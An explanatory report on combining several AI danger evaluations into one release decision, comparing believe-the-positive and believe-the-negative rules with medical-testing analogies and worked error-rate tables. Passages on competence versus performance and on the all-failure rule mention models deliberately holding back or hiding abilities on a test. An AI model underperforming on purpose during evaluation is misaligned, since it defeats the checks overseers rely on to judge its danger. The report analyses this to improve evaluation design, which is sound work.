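# Serial and Parallel Combination Rules for AI Danger Evaluations

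## Reading a danger evaluation as a diagnostic test

AI developers test a new model for dangerous capabilities and tendencies before they release it. For a serious danger they usually run several tests, because no single test is reliable, and sometimes the results disagree. A combination rule turns the separate results into one decision. Doctors face the same problem when they order several imperfect tests for one disease, and medical statistics has two standard rules for it, which are to act if any result is positive or to act only if all of them are.

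Suppose a developer has run five evaluations to find out whether a model can help an untrained person make a known pathogen. The model scores above the danger line on one and below it on the other four. Someone must decide whether to deploy it. Halting is defensible because only one of the five tests may have been good enough to elicit the ability. Deploying is also defensible because a flawed test can make a harmless model look dangerous, and the model stayed below the line four times. The decision-maker needs to know how often such tests err in each direction and how harmful each kind of error would be.

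Suites of this size are common (a suite is the set of evaluations used to make one decision). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers about ten evaluations for biological weapons alone, including trials of how much the model helps people acquire such weapons, virology questions, and tasks on evading DNA order screening. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the degree of help it labels ASL-3, and it deployed the model under the safeguards for that level.

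The decision is not always a yes or no. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that some developers treat a danger threshold as a tripwire, with consequences such as "do not release", while others attach a specific set of safeguards to each threshold. "Halt" can cover both if it means whatever the developer does after a positive verdict and would not have done after a negative one.

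### Thresholds, failures and error rates

A danger evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI model has a specified dangerous capability or tendency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists those usually tested, which include knowledge useful for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

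Most such tests produce a score, and a danger threshold turns the score into a positive or negative result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes the threshold as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous and makes the threat more likely, and recommends that evaluators agree on it while designing the test, not while debating the results. There is also a statistical reason to do this, because a test's error rates depend on its threshold. If someone moves the threshold after seeing the score, the old error rates no longer apply.

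A model fails a danger evaluation, or tests positive, when its result crosses the danger threshold. On a capability test, a model therefore fails by doing well, for example by troubleshooting a virology protocol better than trained virologists. On a test of tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its overseers, "fail" keeps its ordinary sense. Usage in the literature varies. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses the opposite convention, in which a test "fails" when it does not detect the danger.

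Success on a test is also better evidence that a model has a capability than failure is that it lacks one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Evaluators observe only performance, so a poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators prompted it badly, or that it held back. This is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

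Two numbers describe how often a test is right:

- Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that a dangerous model fails the evaluation.
- Specificity (Sp) is the probability that a safe model does not fail it.

A dangerous model that does not fail is a false negative, which has probability 1 − Se. A safe model that fails is a false positive, which has probability 1 − Sp. Both probabilities are conditional on whether the model is dangerous, which the decision-maker doesn't know. She wants the probability that the model is dangerous given its result. To calculate that, she also needs the prior probability, which is the probability, before anyone runs the suite, that the model is dangerous.

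Take one test with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.90, and a prior probability of 1%. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 10 would be dangerous:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails the evaluation | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Does not fail | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of failing models that are dangerous, is 8/107, or 7.5%. The negative predictive value, the share of non-failing models that are safe, is 891/893, or 99.8%. A failed evaluation therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous more than sevenfold, but more than nine out of ten failures are still false alarms.

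The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. It is the probability of a result from a dangerous model divided by the probability of that result from a safe one. For a failure it is 0.80/0.10 = 8, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 8 to 99. For a non-failure it is 0.20/0.90, about 0.22, which lowers the probability of danger from 1% to about 0.2%.

The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a chapter of an online statistics text, gives the counts from a study of mammography. Of 4,514 women with a positive mammogram, 629 had breast cancer, a positive predictive value of 13.9%. Of 117,841 women with a negative mammogram, 117,744 (99.9%) did not have breast cancer. The counts imply a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 97%, both higher than those of the test in the table. The positive predictive value was low because only about 0.6%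 of the women had cancer.

The prior is the least reliable of the three inputs for an AI model. An epidemiologist can count cases in a population, but there is no population of comparable models whose dangers are known, so the prior has to be a judgement. It can be based on things like how the previous model did and how much more capable the new one is in general. Doctors do something similar when they adjust a population figure after taking a patient's history. The judgement matters a great deal, because with a prior of 30% instead of 1%, the same failed evaluation would put the probability of danger at 77%.

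### Believe the positive, believe the negative

With two or more tests, results can be discordant, meaning the model fails some evaluations and not others. Each of the two medical rules is named for the result it follows in that case. "Believe the positive" means halting if the model fails at least one evaluation, so for danger evaluations it can be called the any-failure rule. "Believe the negative", or the all-failure rule, means halting only if the model fails every evaluation. When all the tests agree, the two rules give the same decision.

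Different fields have given the rules different names. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) lists many of the synonyms, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) adds "Any+" and "Both+".

| | Any-failure rule | All-failure rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
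| Medical statistics | believe the positive | believe the negative |
| Boolean logic | OR | AND |
| Positivity criterion | disjunctive | conjunctive |
| Heuristic | any | all |
| Named after test order | parallel | serial |

The "believe" names were in use by 1989, when Marshall published *The Predictive Value of Simple Rules for Combining Two Diagnostic Tests*. They later appeared in Pepe's textbook on medical tests, which *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) cites for the rules' basic properties. Believing the positive raises both sensitivity and the number of false positives, and believing the negative lowers both. In Broemeling's hypothetical data on lung cancer scans, CT alone detected 68% of the cancers and MRI alone detected 60%. Believing the positive detected 92% but flagged 58% of the patients without cancer. Believing the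 negative detected 37% and flagged 9% of the patients without cancer.

Any-failure and all-failure are two of the 16 possible rules that Böttcher and colleagues count for combining two tests. Two tests have four possible result pairs, and a rule assigns a positive or negative verdict to each. Most of the rules are useless (one gives a positive verdict whatever the results). If each test does better than chance, the only rules that no other rule beats outright are any-failure (OR), all-failure (AND) and relying on a single test. With five tests there are 32 result patterns and over four billion possible rules, so people use simple families of them. Fanshawe and colleagues mention the majority rule, which gives a positive verdict when more than half of the results are positive. It is one of the k-of-n rules, which trigger a halt when the model fails at least k of n evaluations. Any-failure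 is the case k = 1, and all-failure is k = n.

Neither rule is the default in medicine, even for a single disease. In surveys of how far Covid had spread, researchers in Slovenia required two positive results before counting a person as positive, while in Santiago, Chile, one positive result out of four was enough.

In AI there is some tendency to believe positive results, and a modelling assumption can introduce it unnoticed. Bova and colleagues estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test has detected, which is the any-failure rule applied to a scale. They also assume that a test never detects a level of danger above the model's true one, which amounts to a specificity of 1. If that held, a single positive would be conclusive and the any-failure rule would produce no false alarms, but at a specificity of 0.90 it does produce them.

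### Running order is a separate choice

"Serial" and "parallel" are ambiguous because they also describe the order in which people run tests. Fanshawe and colleagues use "serial" for testing in which the result of one test determines whether the patient gets the next, and "parallel" for testing in which every patient gets every test.

The serial rule could have taken its name from the order in which tests are run. One serial strategy for latent tuberculosis starts with a skin test and gives a blood test only to people whose skin test is positive. A positive diagnosis therefore requires two positive results, which is the all-failure rule. But a serial order also works with the other rule, because a developer who halts on any failure can run evaluations one at a time and stop testing at the first failure.

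Böttcher and colleagues worked through all four combinations of order and rule for two tests. Sensitivity and specificity depend on the rule but not on whether the tests run together or in sequence. The order affects how many runs are needed, as the table above shows. Giving both tests to each of the 1,000 models takes 2,000 runs. In serial order, the all-failure rule takes 1,107 runs because only the 107 models that fail the first test need the second. The any-failure rule takes 1,893 because the other 893 models need it instead. When failures are rare, serial testing therefore saves almost half the runs under the all-failure rule but very few under the any-failure rule.

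The equality assumes that each evaluation works the same way wherever it falls in the order. That is plausible for an automated benchmark but less so for expert red-teaming, where the experts may grade more severely if they know that the model has already failed another evaluation. Stopping early also means the developer never learns whether the skipped evaluation would have agreed. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates from studies with this kind of conditional testing are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for it.

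### One danger or several

Everything so far concerns several tests of the same danger. The model either has the ability or lacks it, so if it fails one evaluation and passes four, at least one of the five results is wrong. The combination rule is a way to weigh this conflicting evidence about a single fact.

Tests of different dangers don't conflict in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers human-run and automated evaluations of whether the model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and separate evaluations of cyber skills such as exploiting software flaws. A model could fail the cyber set and not the biological one, and every result could be correct. Applying an all-failure rule across the two sets would make no sense, because it would clear a model that could help build a weapon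 just because it was bad at hacking.

Böttcher and colleagues give a medical example. When influenza A and B are both circulating, a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has influenza can run a test for each strain and count either positive. Either strain is influenza, so this rule would be right even if both tests were perfect. It is less settled whether the same rule applies to dangers. Ziosi and colleagues list it as unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, and they note that traditional risk management sometimes allows a reduction in one risk to offset another. Better error rates would not resolve this, because it is a disagreement about which risks to accept.

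Some suites are harder to sort because they test different steps towards one danger. For example, evading DNA-order screening and troubleshooting virology work are separate abilities, and someone making a pathogen might need help with both. If so, a model with only one of them is not dangerous in the relevant sense, and the rule should require both failures. If help with either step would be enough, one failure should count. Developers have to decide which case applies, based on their account of how the harm would happen, before they pick a rule.

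### The running example

The derivations below use an invented suite of either two or five tests, all targeting the same danger. Each test has Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.90, and the prior is 1% unless stated otherwise. These round numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real danger evaluation.

The example also assumes that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among dangerous models, and separately among safe ones, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. Böttcher and colleagues note that medical writers commonly make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other. Real results may well be correlated, and there are obvious ways for evaluations of the same AI model to be wrong together.

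Another simplification is to treat every result as positive or negative. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the evaluation appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Under a rule in medicine called "believe the extreme", a patient gets a further test only if the initial result is indeterminate. A developer who counts failures has to decide whether an inconclusive result is one of them, preferably before seeing which model that decision would hold back.

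## Halting on any failed evaluation (believe the positive)

Under the any-failure rule, a developer releases a model only if it gets through every evaluation without a failure. A dangerous model avoids failing evaluation i with probability 1 − Seᵢ, and a safe one avoids failing it with probability Spᵢ. If the evaluations are conditionally independent, the chance of avoiding all n failures is the product of the separate chances, so:

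- Combined Se = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)…(1 − Seₙ)
- Combined Sp = Sp₁ × Sp₂ × … × Spₙ

When tests almost never produce false positives, halting on any positive raises sensitivity while adding few false alarms. Böttcher and colleagues list three rapid Covid tests with median sensitivities of 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7% and specificities of 99.7%, 99.0% and 100%. If their errors were independent, treating any positive result as an infection would detect 97.5% of infections and wrongly flag 1.3% of uninfected people.

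The tests in the running example have a specificity of 0.90, so the trade is worse. Two of them give a combined sensitivity of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a combined specificity of 0.9² = 0.81. Five give 0.9997 and 0.59. Here is what happens to 10,000 models at a 1% prior, so that 100 are dangerous:

| | One test | Two tests | Five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models halted | 80 | 96 | 99.97 |
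| Dangerous models released | 20 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Safe models halted | 990 | 1,881 | 4,054 |
| Safe models released | 8,910 | 8,019 | 5,846 |
| Share of halted models that are dangerous | 7.5% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Share of released models that are dangerous | 0.22% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

With two tests, about one in 20 halted models is dangerous, compared with about one in 2,000 released models. Of the 1,977 halted models, 1,814 had discordant results, failing one test and passing the other. Only 32 of those (1.8%) are dangerous, a rate barely above the prior.

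Each extra test also produces more false alarms per dangerous model caught than the one before. The second catches 16 more dangerous models and halts 891 more safe ones, or about 56 false alarms per extra catch. The ratio rises to about 250 for the third test and about 5,000 for the fifth, because few dangerous models are left to find and each test still stops a tenth of the safe models that reach it. Whether 56 or 5,000 is too many depends on how serious a missed dangerous model is compared with a false alarm.

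### False alarms grow with the suite

More specific tests only slow the loss of safe models as tests are added. Twenty independent tests, each with a specificity of 0.95, clear 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of safe models. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, analyzes this case for release gates, the automated checks that a machine learning model must pass before it ships. These gates commonly require a model to pass every test, which is the any-failure rule. Pollanen proves that the share of good models kept tends to zero as the suite grows, so a suite can become "almost perfectly precise and almost useless".

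Pollanen also suggests why teams choose the rule anyway. If test errors are equally correlated among good and bad models, requiring one more pass always makes the released models more trustworthy. A team that considers only the quality of its released models will therefore require every pass, however many good models it rejects.

Toxicologists have run into this problem with the batteries of laboratory tests for genetic damage that regulators use to predict whether a chemical causes cancer. Kirkland and colleagues checked a battery of three against a database of over 700 chemicals, and *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* summarises the result. The battery detected 93% of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, but about 80% of the 177 that don't also tested positive at least once. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that a chemical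 is carcinogenic by less than 1.2. Three independent tests would have the same false positive rate if each had a specificity of about 0.58.

One remedy is to raise the thresholds. To keep the combined specificity at 0.90 with n independent tests, each test needs a specificity of 0.90 to the power 1/n, which for twenty tests is about 0.995. But a higher threshold also lets more of the dangerous models pass. Broemeling's *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011) gives mammogram scores, from 1 to 5, for 60 women, half of whom had cancer. Counting a 4 or 5 as positive caught 23 of the 30 cancers and flagged 8 of the 30 healthy women. Counting only a 5 would have removed all the false alarms but caught only 12 cancers.

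Working out the cost for the running example requires an assumption about how scores vary. A common one, which Broemeling also uses, is that the scores of each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose the two distributions have the same spread. A test with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.90 then has its threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average safe model and 0.84 below the average dangerous one. Moving the threshold up until the suite's combined specificity is 0.90 gives:

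| Tests in the suite | Sp needed per test | Se left per test | Combined Se |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |

In the last row, each test misses two-thirds of dangerous models, but the suite misses only about three in 10,000 and halts no more safe models than a single test would. Raising thresholds works this well only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the tests' errors are independent. If all twenty tests missed the same models, the suite would catch only a third of the dangerous ones. The second is that all twenty test for the same danger. If only one covers a particular danger, it will miss that danger 67% of the time instead of 20%.

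The alternative is to make each test more accurate, for example by adding questions or expert trials. Raising specificity to 0.995 while keeping sensitivity at 0.80 would require the average safe and dangerous scores to be 3.4 standard deviations apart instead of 2.1. If the spread came entirely from the limited number of test items, that would take about 2.6 times as many items per test. In practice some of the spread has other causes, such as poor prompting, and more items wouldn't reduce it.

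### The burden of proof

Vets use the any-failure rule when missing a disease would have serious consequences. Mississippi State University Extension's *Principles of Diagnostic Testing Series* gives the example of disease eradication programmes. Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel* describes the approach as asking the animal to "prove" that it is healthy. In its worked example, 100 of 1,000 animals have a disease. A cheap antibody test finds 65 of them. The vet then gives the animals that tested negative a more expensive test, which finds another 31. Together the tests have 96% sensitivity and 81% specificity, the same as the two tests in the running example. But 36% of the animals that test positive are diseased, while 5% of the halted models are dangerous, because the disease is ten times as common as dangerous models are in the running example.

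How much harm this burden of proof does depends on the kind of test. Ohio State University's other examples include culturing *Salmonella* from horse faeces, which is hard to do but has a specificity of 100%. Vets can therefore repeat the culture to find more infected horses without flagging healthy ones. Some danger evaluations are probably closer to a culture. A model that writes a working exploit for a software flaw has shown that it can, and the remaining doubt is whether the exploit is dangerous enough to matter. A quiz score that stands in for laboratory skill is more like the antibody test.

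Statistics has a formal version of the same burden of proof. A hypothesis test starts from a claim, the null hypothesis, which the tester rejects only on strong evidence. The test's level, α, is the highest probability of rejecting the claim when it is true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, instead used the null hypothesis that a product fails at least one of its standards. His example was upholstery fabric, which had nine standards, including ones for strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests the fabric against each standard at level α and accepts it only if it passes every test.

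Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union (the fabric fails standard 1, or standard 2, and so on), and the buyer wants evidence of an intersection (it meets standard 1, and standard 2, and so on). *Familial inference* (2022) credits the method to Berger (1982).

For an AI model, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in at least one respect, and the developer releases it only if every evaluation is clean. The level of each evaluation is its miss rate, 1 − Se. In Berger's proof, suppose the model has danger i. The developer can release it only if evaluation i is clean, which has probability at most 1 − Seᵢ. Requiring the other evaluations to be clean as well can only lower the probability of release. So if each evaluation has a sensitivity of at least 0.80 for its own danger, the developer releases a dangerous model at most 20% of the time.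 This holds for any number of evaluations and any relation between their errors, with no correction for the number of tests.

The true risk is often well below the limit. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives α² as the chance that two independent tests both wrongly reject true null hypotheses. In the running example, the miss rate for two tests of the same danger is therefore 0.2² = 0.04. The limit matters most for suites that cover different dangers. Berger found that the risk is highest when one property just misses its standard and all the others are very good. In AI evaluations, this corresponds to a model that is slightly too good at hacking and harmless in every other way, because only the hacking evaluation has a real chance of stopping it.

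*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that these tests are so cautious that researchers may even raise α for each one. A developer who did this would accept more misses per evaluation. That is reasonable if several evaluations cover the same danger, as the second table shows, but reckless if only one does.

The guarantee requires the developer to halt some safe models. Berger also showed that, under somewhat stricter conditions, no other rule in which better results never turn an acceptance into a rejection accepts more good products at the same level. This result applies when every standard is mandatory. Pollanen, who studies tests that are all noisy readings of one criterion, finds that more lenient gates can work, but says that requirements which are mandatory in their own right belong in separate checks, all of which a model must pass.

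### Counting false alarms instead

A developer can also start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the model is safe in every respect, and reject it if the model fails any evaluation. The combination rule is the same, but the error to control is now halting a safe model. The probability of at least one false alarm across the suite is the family-wise error rate, which is 19% for two tests in the running example and 41% for five. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted family-wise error rate by the number of tests. If a developer will accept a 10% chance of halting a safe model and has twenty tests, each can have a false-positive rate of up to 0.5%. This matches the specificity of 0.995 in the second table.

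The multiple-testing correction applies only to claims about the whole suite. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) explains that running more tests raises the chance that at least one positive result is false, but not the chance that any given positive result is false. A cyber evaluation has the same false-positive rate whether the developer runs two tests or twenty.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rules Spotify uses to decide whether to release a product change. A change must pass every guardrail test, which checks that it does not damage a given measure by more than a set margin. The significance level for these tests needs no adjustment, but when Spotify designs the experiment, it corrects for the greater chance that a good change will fail one of them. Drug regulators reason the same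 way. Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials* reports that a trial needs no adjustment for multiple tests when the drug must show a benefit on two separate outcomes, though the trial may be more likely to miss a real benefit.

At least one AI developer has corrected in the other direction. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether a pre-release model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans with or without the model, and specialists scored them without knowing which were which. The study counted the model's help as material if, on any one measure, plans improved by at least a tenth of the scale and the difference was significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.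 This had to hold both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people improving an existing one. Only the radiological plans met the standard.

This approach presumes that the model is harmless until the results show otherwise, and correcting for multiple comparisons makes that presumption harder to overturn. With twenty comparisons, each must reach the 0.25% level instead of the 5% level. In a one-sided test, a comparison that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would then have about a 37% chance. A dangerous model might still show effects on several measures, which would make up for some of the loss. But the correction reduces false alarms by making it easier for a dangerous model to get through, so a developer whose main worry is releasing one should be reluctant to use it.

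### The incentive against adding tests

The any-failure rule gives developers a reason to test less, because an additional evaluation can cause a halt but cannot prevent one. In the running example, a sixth test would lower a safe model's chance of clearance from 59% to 53%. A developer that believes its model is safe and chooses its own evaluations will be tempted to leave the test out or set its threshold too high for the model to reach.

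Similar pressure may have existed in toxicology. Pesticide regulators require three laboratory tests for genetic damage, but *Assessment of the three-test genetic toxicology battery for groundwater metabolites* reports that many regulators in other sectors, including medicines and cosmetics, have accepted that three are unnecessary. It cites Kirkland and colleagues' 2005 analyses, which found that combining more tests increased sensitivity but tended to reduce specificity. Requiring fewer tests isn't necessarily bad, since a test that mostly adds false alarms should be dropped.

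The developer's incentive to skip a new evaluation does little harm when that evaluation repeats what the others do. A sixth independent test of the same danger would catch only about one more of every 3,900 dangerous models. Skipping the evaluation matters much more if it covers a danger that no one has tested for, or elicits an ability that the other tests missed, because it could then catch a large share of the dangerous models that now get through. But the rule discourages both kinds of test equally, because the developer loses as many safe releases by adding one as by adding the other.

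The most direct remedy is to limit the developer's freedom to shorten the list of evaluations. An outside body could choose them, or the developer could commit to them before training ends.

A developer could also raise the thresholds as the suite grows, so that a safe model's chance of clearance stays the same. This works well for several tests of one danger, but badly across different dangers, because each new test would weaken the only protection against some of the others. The sensible compromise is to give each danger a fixed allowance of false alarms, divide it among that danger's tests, and accept that testing for a new danger will halt some more safe models.

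Developers would also have less reason to avoid running a danger evaluation if a failure led first to a closer investigation instead of an immediate halt. Similarly, a chemical that tests positive in the laboratory battery often goes on to animal studies, which give a better estimate of the risk to humans. But a halt would then require a positive result at both stages, so a dangerous model could be missed at either one.

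Rules that tolerate some failures also create a bad incentive, because a developer can get a model released by adding easy evaluations. Suppose a developer halts only when a model fails a majority of its evaluations, and the model fails two out of three. If the developer adds two evaluations that the model is certain to pass, it has failed only two out of five and can be released. Under the any-failure rule, the two failures would still halt the model however many easy evaluations the developer added.

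## Halting only when every evaluation fails (believe the negative)

Under the all-failure rule, a developer halts a model only if it fails every evaluation, so a single clean result is enough to release it. A dangerous model fails evaluation i with probability Seᵢ, and a safe one fails it with probability 1 − Spᵢ. If the evaluations are conditionally independent, these chances multiply:

- Combined Se = Se₁ × Se₂ × … × Seₙ
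- Combined Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)…(1 − Spₙ)

These are the any-failure formulas with sensitivity and specificity swapped. Each extra evaluation gives a safe model another chance to clear itself, and it gives a dangerous model another chance to slip through. In the running example, two tests give a combined sensitivity of 0.8² = 0.64 and a combined specificity of 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Five tests give 0.33 and 0.99999. Out of 10,000 models at a 1% prior:

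| | One test | Two tests | Five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models halted | 80 | 64 | 33 |
| Dangerous models released | 20 | 36 | 67 |
| Safe models halted | 990 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Safe models released | 8,910 | 9,801 | 9,899.9 |
| Share of halted models that are dangerous | 7.5% | 39% | 99.7% |
| Share of released models that are dangerous | 0.22% | 0.37% | 0.67% |

With two tests, about 40% of halted models are dangerous, compared with 5% under the any-failure rule. With five tests, almost all halted models are dangerous, but the developer releases two-thirds of the dangerous models. Release is then very weak evidence of safety, because 0.67% of released models are dangerous, compared with 1% of all models.

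Of the 36 dangerous models released after two tests, four passed both and 32 failed one. The any-failure rule would have halted those 32, along with 1,782 safe models that also failed exactly one test. Here, the all-failure rule therefore releases one more dangerous model for about every 56 safe models it avoids halting.

The tradeoff gets worse as the suite grows. With a third test, the developer releases 89 more safe models and 13 more dangerous ones, or about seven safe models for each dangerous one. By the fifth test, hardly any false alarms remain, and the developer releases about nine additional dangerous models for each additional safe one.

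### The least sensitive test sets the limit

Under this rule, a dangerous model is halted only if it fails every evaluation, including the least sensitive one, so the suite's sensitivity can't exceed that of its least sensitive evaluation. A safe model is cleared if it passes any evaluation, so the suite's specificity is at least that of its most specific evaluation. Both bounds hold however the evaluations' errors are related.

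One weak evaluation can therefore make a good suite far less sensitive. If a developer adds a third test with a sensitivity of 0.30 to the two in the running example, the combined sensitivity drops from 0.64 to 0.19. A developer who wants to release a model needs only one evaluation that the model is sure to pass, and a model that hides its abilities would need to do so on only one test.

The rule looks better if the developer lowers the danger thresholds to compensate. To keep the combined sensitivity at 0.80 with n independent tests, each test needs a sensitivity of 0.80 to the power 1/n. If scores again follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the results are:

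| Tests in the suite | Se needed per test | Sp left per test | Combined Sp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.81 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.989 | 0.43 | 0.99999 |

In the last row, more than half of safe models fail each test, but almost none fail all twenty. The low combined rate depends on the tests' errors being independent, as does raising thresholds under the any-failure rule.

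How cautious a suite is depends on its thresholds as well as its combination rule. An any-failure suite of two tests can match the all-failure suite's combined sensitivity of 0.80 if the developer raises the thresholds. Its combined specificity is then 0.954, close to the all-failure suite's 0.963. The rules differ much more when the thresholds are fixed in advance, as they should be, and not adjusted for the rule.

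### Screening, then confirming

The all-failure rule is most familiar as a screening test followed by a confirmatory one. The developer runs the second evaluation only if the model fails the first, and halts only if the model fails both.

The number of tests this takes follows from the probability that the first result leaves the verdict open. Böttcher and colleagues give the formulas. If p is the prior probability of danger, then the expected number of tests per model, for a suite of two, is:

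- All-failure rule: 1 + p × Se₁ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)
- Any-failure rule: 1 + p(1 − Se₁) + (1 − p)Sp₁

In the running example, the all-failure rule needs an average of 1.11 tests per model and the any-failure rule needs 1.89. The gap widens as the suite grows. With five tests, the averages are 1.13 and 4.07, because most models are safe and a safe model usually passes the first test, which ends testing under the all-failure rule. At a prior of 30%, the averages for two tests are closer, at 1.31 and 1.69.

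The order of the evaluations affects the cost of testing but not its accuracy. Once a model passes one evaluation, the all-failure rule releases it regardless of the other results, so stopping early can't change the verdict. The combined sensitivity is also a product, which is the same in any order.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, point out that under the all-failure rule, low cost and a low rate of positive results both favor running a test first, since each positive result triggers the other test. Let c be the cost of a test and f the probability that a model fails it. Under their cost formula, running test 1 first costs c₁ + f₁c₂ on average, and running test 2 first costs c₂ + f₂c₁. Test 1 should therefore go first if c₁/(1 − f₁) is less than c₂/(1 − f₂), where each side is a test's cost divided by its chance of ending the sequence.

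For a dangerous capability, the cheap test is usually an automated benchmark and the expensive one is a trial with human participants. Suppose the trial costs 100 times as much as the benchmark, and both have the error rates of the running example. If the benchmark costs one unit, running both tests on every model costs 101 units per model. Running the trial only when a model fails the benchmark reduces the average to 11.7 units. Under the any-failure rule, the average would fall only to 90.3 units, because the developer would need to run the trial whenever a model passed the benchmark.

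Covid testing shows the same pattern with more realistic figures. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated a rapid antigen test followed by a laboratory PCR test for anyone who tested positive. They assumed a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% for the rapid test, and 90% and 98% for PCR. The combination had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 99.94%. In a population of 100,000 with 50 infections, the laboratory processed 3,034 samples instead of 100,000, and the average wait for a result fell from 24 hours to about 1.2. False positives fell from 2,999 with the rapid test alone to 60. But the sequence found only 32 of the 50 infected people, and 15 of the 18 it missed never got a PCR test because their rapid test was negative.

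The main weakness of using a benchmark as a screen is that the dangerous models it misses never reach the human trial. Fanshawe and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, noting that a first test with poor sensitivity harms the whole sequence even if the second test is excellent. Suppose the human trial is better than the benchmark, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. The sequence still catches only 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of dangerous models, fewer than the 80% the benchmark would catch alone.

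The remedy is to make the screen easy to fail. If the developer lowers the benchmark's threshold until its sensitivity is 0.95, its specificity falls to about 0.68 under the normal model used above. About a third of models then go on to the trial, and the average cost rises from 11.7 units to about 33. In return, the sequence catches 90% of dangerous models and halts only 0.6% of safe ones. A model that passes such a screen should almost certainly be safe, even if failing it isn't good evidence of danger.

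Running evaluations in sequence also takes time. Böttcher and colleagues observe that when tests are slow, doctors may prefer to run them together to avoid a long delay between the first and the second. A human trial can take weeks, so a developer close to a release date might start it before the benchmark results are in and accept the extra cost. Otherwise, the pressure to release may lead the developer to cut the confirmatory trial short.

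### Rerunning a failed evaluation

A developer can adopt the all-failure rule without meaning to. Suppose a model fails an evaluation, someone suspects a fluke, and the team reruns the evaluation and releases the model after a clean result. The team has then required two failures for a halt. If the runs are independent, sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.64. If the team allows a second rerun and releases the model when either rerun is clean, sensitivity falls to 0.51. With ten reruns, the team would halt only about 9% of dangerous models.

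The sensitivity falls because the team reruns only the failures. If it reran every evaluation and counted only the second result, the sensitivity would stay at 0.80. The team often has good reasons to discard a result, such as a bug in the scoring code. It can ask itself whether it would have looked for the bug, and discarded the result, if the model had passed.

A clean rerun after a failure is more reassuring when the prior probability of danger is low. At a 1% prior, it leaves only a 1.8% chance that the model is dangerous. At a 30% prior, it lowers the probability only from 77% to 43%, but the all-failure rule would still release the model.

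Real reruns are not independent. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed data from 1,309 patients in Oxford who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. If the results were independent, about 116 of those 129 would have tested negative on the repeat, but only 66 did. Requiring two positives therefore left 63 false alarms instead of about 13. Of the patients with two positives, 11% had cancer, compared with the 39% that independence would imply. Eight of the nine patients with cancer who tested positive the first time did so again, but nine patients are too few to say much about sensitivity.

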